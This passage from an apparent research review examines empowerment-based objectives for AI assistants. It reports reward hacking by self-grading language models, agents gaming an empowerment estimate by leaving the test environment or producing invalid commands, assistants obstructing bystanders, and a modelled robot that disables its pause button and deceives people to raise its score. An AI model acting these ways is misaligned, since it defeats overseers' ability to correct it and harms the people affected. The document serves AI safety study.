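The new assistant did best in every kitchen, improving on an assistant that acted at random by 21 to 40 percent. The other two methods were weak competitors, since the random assistant did at least as well as both.

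In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to it. Finishing a different pot that was nearly full might have produced soup sooner. But filling the pot the person had chosen gave the person's action more effect, which the assistant had learned to increase. Whether this is good assistance depends on whether the person would rather have soup sooner or have more say in how it is made.

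The assistant also needed to plan ahead. When Myers and colleagues made it choose whichever action empowered the person most at that moment, it did far worse than with the usual discount factor of 0.9. They didn't test it with real people.

They also point out that an assistant that can limit what it observes might raise its score without helping anyone. They don't give an example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a person always walks to whichever of two rooms contains the kettle. An assistant that can see the kettle knows where the person will go, so it learns nothing from their first step and scores 0 bits. If the assistant avoids looking at the kettle, the first step reveals which room the person will end up in, and the assistant scores 1 bit. The person has the same control in both cases, so raising the score this way would be close to wireheading.

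### People the assistant doesn't serve

In these games, the assistant was meant to help everyone except the pursuers in tag. Homes and hospitals also contain other people, and nobody wants the assistant to obstruct them. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander to the grid. The assistant increases only the user's options, while the bystander pursues a goal of their own. The user and the bystander don't compete, because they earn separate rewards and can both stand on the same goal at once.

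Yang and colleagues first designed four grids by hand and trained assistants in them with four signals: an estimate of effective empowerment, the variance measure of Du and colleagues, and the discrete and entropic choice measures of Franzmeyer and colleagues. In one grid, assistants trained with any of the four signals pushed a box into a hallway and cut off the bystander.

They then generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout they compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment.

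| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points, so the two objectives did about equally badly in the first two rows. With the more capable assistants, maximising empowerment did much less harm than pursuing the user's goal. A bystander would therefore have had no reason to prefer an assistant that inferred goals.

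The rates also depend on how Yang and colleagues built the layouts. Their program surrounds the user with boxes at the start and tries to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's path. The assistant therefore has a good reason to move boxes, and doing so could block a path that was clear. If bystanders were usually the ones blocked at the start, moving boxes might help them more often.

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the greatest harm and found different causes. An assistant that could only push got boxes stuck near the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. One that could also pull sometimes built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. An assistant outside the grid left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user would never need to go there.

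The most surprising result is that giving an assistant the power to freeze the bystander in place didn't increase the harm under empowerment. Yang and colleagues think this is because their calculation assumes that the bystander will move at random in future, whatever the assistant does. The assistant therefore gets little credit for making the bystander more predictable. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben's lamp, an AI that maximised Ann's empowerment did gain by making Ben keep still, because the calculation reflected changes in Ben's habits. A more accurate model of the bystander could thus give an assistant a stronger reason to restrain them.

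Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which harm to the bystander is certain. Suppose a trained assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense five more times than a random assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits each time. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from these extra actions and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions make up the loss. The result is mostly arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on what an assistant learns to do as well as on the shape of the room.

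### Adding the bystander to the score

Yang and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 110 layouts with different key and goal positions. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

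It also reduced the user's reward significantly, while the bystander's reward rose. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and note that no formula determines what the weights should be. A hospital might accept a robot serving a nurse a little less well so that patients can move around freely, but someone who bought a robot to help them out of bed might not accept a similar loss. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each one can do.

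In the game of tag, the assistants learned to obstruct three pursuers, which Franzmeyer and colleagues reasonably counted as protection. On Yang's grids, an assistant that gets in someone's way is doing harm. The scores in both studies count only the options of the person being served, so they don't distinguish obstructing a pursuer from obstructing a patient. Myers and colleagues also warn that changing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

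### Settings chosen by watching people succeed

None of the formulas in these studies includes the person's goal, but the settings that made them work often depended on it. With a larger weight, a copilot that had been helpful wouldn't land. Du and colleagues' method failed at both the door and the corridor when the horizon was 10 steps instead of 2, while Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistants needed a long horizon to pass both tests. The researchers found this out by checking whether the craft landed or the leader got the apple.

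An unlimited horizon worked in both of those tests, but it is practical only in very small worlds. It also treats a cell the leader could reach in one step the same as one it could reach in twelve, and it would miss serious but temporary harm, such as a door that stays shut for an hour while someone needs medicine on the other side. Yang and colleagues used three steps throughout, so their results don't show whether an assistant that looked further ahead would have treated bystanders better.

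### Whether the assistants could tamper

None of the four studies gave an assistant an action that overwrites its score or the data behind it. Du and colleagues calculated the score by running the simulator forward. In foraging and tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues took it directly from the leader's decision-making program. Yang and colleagues calculated it by simulating the moves of everyone on the grid. An assistant could change these scores only by changing the situation.

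Myers and colleagues' assistant came closest to such an opportunity, because its score came from networks trained on the games it played, so its behaviour affected their training data. But it received the whole state of the game at every step and couldn't choose to observe less, so the experiments didn't test the kind of cheating they warn about.

The failures in these studies are therefore manipulation, not wireheading. The hovering craft really did have many places to go, and the leader outside the blocked corridor had more possible next moves. But the assistant's own score wouldn't have revealed either failure. The researchers noticed them because they also counted landings and apples, and Yang and colleagues noticed the harm to bystanders because they calculated a score for people whom the assistant ignored. To notice such failures outside a simulation, someone would have to know which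 outcomes to measure.

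## Language models trained on such signals or observed in use

A full test of wireheading with human empowerment would need a model that is rewarded for a person's empowerment and can tamper with that reward. Recent experiments with language models have tested parts of this separately.

| Setting | What the researchers scored | Did the score shape training? | Could the model write the score itself? |
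|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant | How predictable a programmer's text is, as a rough guide to the programmer's empowerment | Yes | No |
| Agents that use websites and tools | The agent's own effective empowerment | No | No |
| Models that grade their own answers | The model's grade | Yes, in one of three conditions | Yes |
| Real conversations with a chatbot | The risk of distorting a user's beliefs, judgements or actions | No | No |

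### Completing the predictable part of a text

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong. A programmer who accepts it has to repair the part that isn't what they wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop before the point where the code goes wrong.

Their method starts from finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method finds the longest passage from that point whose probability stays above a cutoff of 2^−η, where the designer chooses η. It then trains the assistant to write that passage and stop.

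Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.50. Their product is about 0.90 after three tokens and 0.45 after four. With an η of 0.32, the cutoff is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The connection with effective empowerment is that a token can't carry more information about the later text than there was uncertainty about the token itself. Writing predictable text therefore gives a programmer almost no influence over the result. Suppose a program of 100 tokens contains 20 yes-or-no decisions that determine the rest. If the assistant writes the other 80 tokens, the programmer makes the same decisions with a fifth of the typing. Their influence per token typed rises from 0.2 bits to 1 bit, although they could have written the same programs without help.

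Unpredictable text isn't necessarily important, though. A choice between two variable names can be as hard to predict as a choice between two algorithms, and the method scores them alike. Relabelling also leaves one-step information unchanged, as with the shuffled panel of buttons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work that makes this point about the keys of an assistive interface. Swapping an editor's keys for accepting and rejecting suggestions, for example, would frustrate programmers without changing the number of bits.

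Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems. A larger language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. They compared the assistant with untrained assistants, some with a limit on the length of their suggestions, and with assistants trained to continue a program for a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

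| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With the empowerment method | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first in all six comparisons, but the standard errors are one to two percentage points, so the 2-point lead in the fifth row could easily be chance. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192 percent over a trained alternative, but only one combination shows an improvement of that size. The improvements over the assistant that learned to write 20 tokens at a time range from about 30 to 190 percent.

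The acceptance rate was a poor guide to usefulness. When Llama-3.3-70B worked with the smaller Llama model, it accepted 54 percent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32 percent from the assistant trained for empowerment. However, it solved only 15.6 percent of problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 28.2 percent with the trained one.

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more, which would be unlikely by chance. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

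| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other. People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less, but a simpler assistant with equally short and infrequent suggestions might have pleased them as much. The training was also less strict than in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 after a pilot study, which puts the cutoff at 1/16. A training passage could run through three decisions, each as uncertain as a coin toss, because their combined probability of 1/8 is still above the cutoff.

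This design gave the assistant no opportunity to wirehead. Ellis and colleagues selected all the passages before training, using fixed programs and an untrained copy of the model, so nothing the assistant did could change the selection. The assistant also learned by imitating those passages and didn't search for ways to raise a score. If a version learned from live sessions and its reward were the unpredictability of the programmer's next token, it could raise that reward with suggestions that left the programmer unsure how to continue.

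### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Effective empowerment can also serve as a test of what an agent can do. Most tests of AI agents require people to write tasks and decide what counts as success, but Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose a measure that needs only transcripts of what an agent saw and did. They estimate it with the matching game that Myers and colleagues used for assistants, in which a network picks out what really happened later, with and without knowing the action. They first convert the text into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. This solves a problem specific to language: "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts sentences would treat them as two.

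The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values in a text version of a gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi. The results were less consistent when the wording varied. When another model rephrased the gridworld's descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting. For the Tower of Hanoi, one analysis also found a small error, but another found that the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

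Song and colleagues then tested four language models on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth site, a shop, showed no such relationship. GPT-4o had higher empowerment there than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, 0.69 bits against 0.50, but completed fewer tasks, 12.8 percent against 15.5. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

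The reward also gave less credit for successes that took more steps, which affected the ranking. On the copy of Reddit, a discussion site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17.1 percent of tasks and GPT-4o completed 14.2 percent. But o3 took more steps, so it earned less reward, and its estimated empowerment was also lower, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. Estimated empowerment may therefore track how efficiently an agent moves around a site better than how often it succeeds.

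Two of the failures show how an agent could score high without doing its job. On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. The variety of outside pages raised its score while it failed its tasks. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Like the output of an echo command, those messages depend on what the agent typed, but the agent has changed nothing that matters to the customer. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the state of the world but have to estimate it from text, so variety in the text can be mistaken for control.

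The measure also tends to be higher when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before starting its tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Mutual information can't be negative, but approximation errors can make the estimate negative.) Most of the evidence comes from passwords, since the difference for usernames alone could be due to chance.

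A correct password scores high because it changes which pages are likely to follow. Suppose a settings page makes up 40 percent of later observations after a correct password, but only 10 percent of all later observations from the login page. Each time that page follows the password, the password scores log₂ (0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. The score is the same whether the agent then corrects a price or deletes the shop's catalogue, and whether it had permission to use the password or stole it. This makes the measure a promising way to detect gains in power, as long as someone then checks how the agent uses its new access.

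None of these agents received reward for empowerment, which the researchers calculated afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would tamper with the measure. The experiments also measured the agent's influence, not a person's. Song and colleagues suggest using their estimate as a training objective, but warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure. An agent trained to increase the estimate could learn to produce varied error messages deliberately.

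### Rewards that a model writes itself

Africa and Ting gave their models control of the reward in one of three conditions by using the model's own grade as the reward. This let Llama earn high rewards for poor summaries. In another condition, the model still graded itself, but an external score set the reward. Both conditions used the same prompt, so any difference in results must come from whether the model's grade set the reward.

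With this training method, a model can stop learning the task. After each answer, training compares the reward with a running average of recent rewards. If the reward is higher, training makes both the answer and the grade more likely. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the model gives its own poor summary a grade of 1, training reinforces the poor summary along with the high grade. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the average is too, and the reward no longer pushes the model towards any particular kind of summary.

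Grade inflation varied between tasks and was worst for summaries. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, models that controlled their reward overstated their accuracy by only about 0.20. When the grade had no effect on reward, models inflated their grades almost not at all on film reviews or single-digit arithmetic. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is then less likely to earn a high reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do useful work and wirehead at the same time.

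This is direct evidence that training will exploit a reward channel that designers leave open. It doesn't show that a model would tamper with a protected one, because Africa and Ting asked for the grade and used it as the reward. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when these don't affect reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it. The grade doesn't measure anyone's options, so a closer test for human empowerment would reward an assistant for its own report of how many options its user has, and compare that report with an independent count.

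Other researchers reward a model for its own confidence or for agreement among its answers. Neither signal measures options, but both can rise while performance gets worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving the majority answer eventually makes it give its most probable answer every time, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, this training eventually raises agreement from 60 to 100 percent and lowers accuracy from 40 percent to zero. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report that continued training on average confidence can raise confidence while making reasoning less accurate. They reduce the problem by rewarding only answers that win enough support in comparisons with other answers. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026),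 in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that even a reward that depends on correctness as well as stated confidence can, if badly designed, encourage a model to answer wrongly so that its stated confidence matches the result.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

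This definition is very different from empowerment measured in bits. Under it, a prisoner with few options can be empowered by seeing their situation clearly and acting on their own values. Sharma and colleagues also describe someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, so they have an AI write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, it disempowers them, even though they could still have written their own and a count of options would show no loss.

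The definition also depends on a person's values, which are rarely clear from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

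Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01 percent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of all conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the advice may never return to the chat to say so.

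Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them and then ended relationships or confronted people. Such actions can greatly affect a person's life, so they could give the person high effective empowerment. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. User approval may therefore fail to reveal harm that the user hasn't noticed.

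A model trained to maximise such ratings could score higher by misleading the people who give them, much as a reward-seeking agent can get more reward by corrupting its sensor. The study doesn't show that Claude did this. Users often asked for validation, only some chose to rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The study also didn't test a model trained to increase anyone's options.

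Training usually relies on a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, rather than on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. On these artificial prompts, giving the model more replies to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering choices, so it neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

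## Revised measures based on the goals a person can attain

Channel capacity gives the shuffled button panel the same 2 bits as a panel the person understands, because it doesn't measure whether the person can use the buttons to get what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes scoring a person by the goals they are likely to attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and derives most of it from axioms. Neither version involves inferring what a particular person wants. A robot that uses the measure needs a model of the world, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how a person with each goal would behave, including their mistakes.

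### From one goal to a person's power

A goal here is a set of states of the world. The goal of having a lamp on, for example, is the set of all states in which the lamp is on. In the 2026 version, the capability C(s, g) measures how well a person in state s can attain goal g:

- If s already satisfies g, C(s, g) = 1.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, or 0 if there are none.

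The average is taken assuming that the person is trying to attain g. Because γ is slightly below 1, C is the probability that they succeed, reduced a little for each step they need. If γ is 0.99 and the person has a 50% chance of succeeding after two steps, C is 0.5 × 0.99², or about 0.49.

A person's individual power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is a number above 1. Five of the axioms behind this formula do most of the work:

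- Neutrality: only the capabilities count, not which goal each one belongs to.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. This forces ζ above 1.
- Delay: multiplying every capability by the same factor, as an equal delay to every goal would, doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher. This forces the formula to use a power of C.
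- Additivity: power over two unrelated parts of the world adds up. This forces the logarithm.

The axioms don't determine ζ exactly. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric, so that full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k bits and pure chance among them gives −log₂ k bits.

Neutrality is the most important axiom for a stand-in signal. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't fully identify them, so they prefer a robot that makes no assumption about which goals matter. Neutrality has the same drawback as Pattanaik and Xu's count of menu options, because it treats a choice among four insults as giving a person as much power as a choice among four compliments.

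### The button panel with the new measure

The formula does, however, account for whether people get the outcome they aim for. Suppose the exponent is 2, the present state counts as one goal and each of the four outcomes as another, and γ is so close to 1 that discounting is negligible. A person who can read the buttons can attain any outcome with certainty, so their power is log₂(1 + 4) = log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A person who can't read them attains each outcome with probability 1/4, so their power is log₂(1 + 4 × 1/16) = log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. With a γ of 0.99, the figures are 2.30 and 0.32.

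| Panel | Channel capacity | Individual power | Average payoff of the first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 10, 0, 0, 0, and the person knows the wiring | 2 bits | 2.32 bits | 10 |
| The same payoffs, with a shuffle the person doesn't know | 2 bits | 0.32 bits | 2.5 |
| The same payoffs, with every wire shifted by one place and a person who trusts the old labels | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Four different outcomes, all worth 0, and the person knows the wiring | 2 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 |
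| All four buttons produce the outcome worth 10 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 10 |

The new measure therefore detects the shuffled buttons, as long as the robot knows that the person can't read them. It also detects the systematic mistake in the third row, which effective empowerment missed. It still can't distinguish the first panel from the fourth, and it still ranks the fourth above the fifth, because neutrality excludes the payoffs.

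### Several people and an uncertain future

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over the people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give an aggregate of −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person alone contributes 2⁰ = 1 to the sum, so the aggregate falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. This gives a robot a reason not to obstruct bystanders, provided they are on the list of people.

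The aggregate also depends on how many people are on the list. One person with 1 bit gives an aggregate of 1, two such people give 0, and four give −1. If designers added people to the list as they were born, every birth would lower the score at that moment. Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to raise problems of population ethics when it covers very large groups.

Long-term power combines the aggregates for all later moments. It gives extra weight to periods when people have little power and penalises uncertainty about the future. The robot maximises long-term power softly, meaning it usually chooses better actions but sometimes worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the robot expects after taking that action. With a β of 5, an action that is one bit better is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely.

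Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which a perfect maximiser might sacrifice. A high enough score can overcome this protection, as it can in Cannell's design that samples futures. If an error made a terrible plan look ten bits better than a good one, the robot would be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely to choose the terrible plan.

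### Experiments and predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld with a robot and one simulated person. A locked door separated the person from their goal, and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

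This is encouraging, but the assistants of Franzmeyer and colleagues also opened a door and stayed out of a corridor, and the gridworld experiment did not include a comparison with other measures. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

Most of the predicted behaviour comes from toy models. In one, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of the two. Leaving the present state out of the count, the robot gives the person 0 bits if it does one of the tasks without offering a choice. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess and has log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit, so the robot labels the buttons. The 2025 model creates this incentive in general by assuming that people expect the robot to do whatever would harm their goal most, unless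 the robot has ruled that out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot, not for realism.

The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and γ is 0.99. Their capability for each task is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. (The 2025 paper calculated the delay slightly differently and had the robot ask twice.)

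Another prediction is that the robot will avoid overwhelming people with options. If β now describes how reliably a person chooses, the highest-scoring menu has about e^β − 1 options when the exponent is 2. For a β of 3, that is 19 options. A person would pick the option they wanted from that menu only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent on a menu of five. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.8, so the measure still gives a lot of weight to the number of options.

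### Side effects that the designers concede

A robot that maximised this measure might stop people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham model a robot that can disable its own pause button and destroy button. It usually disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive a person of its help, while being paused would do so only for a while.

In one numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100. If the robot expects the person to press the pause button less than about one time in 11, it leaves only that button working, unless the chance of its destruction is negligible. The robot therefore has most reason to disable the pause button when it expects people to use it and believes its help is especially valuable. A robot that overestimated its usefulness could resist the people who had noticed the error.

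The robot might also mislead people about each other. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or compete:

| Choices | First person attains their goal | Second person attains their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The first cooperates, the second competes | 1/3 | 1 |
| The first competes, the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both compete | 1/6 | 1/6 |

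Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to compete. If the robot convinces each person that the other will compete, both cooperate, and the aggregate is about −1.8 bits. If they correctly predict each other's choices, one cooperates and the other competes, and the aggregate is about −3.3 bits. The robot therefore gains by giving both people false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

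The robot could also end up with more power than the person it serves without seeking it. In another example, it opens boxes of switches. Some have labels that people can read, but more have labels that only the robot can read. It gives the person the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't help the person.

Heitzig and Potham also analyze a case much like the wish to die, in which a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Suppose the person has the equivalent of 100 attainable goals while awake, and the robot's γ is 0.99. The robot provides the pill only if it expects the probability that the person takes it to be below about one in a million at each step. Someone who seriously wanted the pill would therefore be unlikely to get it.

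Heitzig and Potham reply that manipulation, refusing to pause and growing inequality between people and AI occur only when they increase human power as the two measure it, so it isn't clear whether these outcomes are undesirable. This reply depends on the measure and the robot's models being right, but people want a pause button partly in case the measure or the models are wrong.

### Errors in the models and the goal list

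The new measure gives a robot less reason to wirehead than observation-based empowerment does. In the warehouse example, commands go into the camera's output and the lamps stay dark. If the robot's model includes this fault, the model predicts that a person who wants lamps one and four lit will not get them, so faking the picture does not raise the robot's score.

The protection depends on the model being accurate. Each of the following errors in the model would raise the computed score without giving anyone more power. The figures use the same settings as the button panel.

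| Error | Correct score | Computed score |
|---|---|---|
| The world model assumes the eight lamps work, but they stay dark | 1 bit | 8.01 bits |
| The model of the person assumes they can read the shuffled buttons | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| The goal list contains 100 near-identical versions of one outcome on the readable panel | 2.32 bits | 6.70 bits |

Someone who saw only the computed scores couldn't detect any of these errors. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal lists, which could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

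A robot might also cause such an error. The 2025 paper suggests using observations to estimate how reliably a person chooses. If a robot could corrupt those observations, it could make a confused person look competent and raise the score by 2 bits without relabelling any buttons. A robot that judges plans by its current model would gain nothing from this, but one that tries to increase the scores it will later compute would have a reason to corrupt the observations.

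The measure does have one advantage, which is that it implies a prediction anyone can test without the robot's help. An auditor can ask the person to produce a particular outcome and count how often they succeed. If the person succeeds only one time in four, the score of 2.32 bits is wrong. Channel capacity implies no such prediction, because it doesn't depend on whether people get what they try for.

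The goal list is harder to test. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that designers could distort it by including more variants of some goals than of others. They suggest instead making every state of the world a goal. This removes the separate list, but whoever decides which details a state includes then has the same influence. For example, if a state includes the exact shade of every wall, being able to choose the paint adds many attainable goals.

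### Serving a person's values without changing them

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they help people correct them and switch them off. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. In Heitzig and Potham's theory, by contrast, the robot accepts a pause as a by-product of maximising human power, and refuses one that would reduce that power too much.

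*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of Harms's earlier work, lists what a corrigible AI would do. It would keep records of its reasoning, alert its user to problems and work on a local scale by default. If a user would prefer that people in another country didn't die of malaria, for example, the AI should be cautious about concluding that the user wants it to solve the problem.

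Harms also tried to write the idea as an equation, in which corrigibility is empowerment multiplied by low impact. If a plan doubled a person's power but lowered the impact factor from 0.9 to 0.4, the product would fall by a ninth.

His formula for power is meant to measure whether outcomes depend on a person's values. It takes how good the outcome is by the person's values when they act on them, and subtracts how good it would be by those same values if they acted on values drawn at random. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer pizza or salad, and the preferred meal is worth 1 and the other 0. If they order freely, they get 1. An order based on randomly drawn values would be worth 0.5 to them on average, so their power is 0.5. If the AI forces them to order pizza whatever they prefer, both figures average 0.5 and their power is zero.

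An AI could also persuade a salad lover to love pizza. To deal with this, Harms considers using the values the person would have if a random event had frozen the AI. The persuasion would then earn the AI no credit, because the calculation would still use the original preference for salad. This safeguard, which has no counterpart in channel capacity, requires the AI to predict what a person would have valued in a situation that didn't occur, and nobody can check that prediction directly.

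Another weakness of the comparison is that the AI can widen the gap by making the alternative worse. If it poisoned whichever meal the person didn't want, making that meal worth −10, the random order would be worth (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. The person's power would rise from 0.5 to 5.5, although they would still eat the same dinner. The low-impact factor would have to prevent this.

Harms considered the 2024 equation close to what he wanted but still wrong. He later concluded that it gives an agent an incentive to ruin the universe, including by taking over the Earth. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially nobody had tested the broader proposal and that there were no benchmarks or training runs for it.

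The list of behaviours is more promising than the equation for detecting wireheading. An AI that did alert its user to problems would report a broken camera or a corrupted score. But the equation's value would reveal neither, because the AI calculates it from its own models of the person and the world. The user would have to trust the AI's reports or check them independently.

### Learned values for the near future

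In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that corrigibility is useful only if an AI starts with the wrong utility function, and isn't useful if human empowerment is already sufficient. He says it might still help a mixed design such as his own, which uses learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term.

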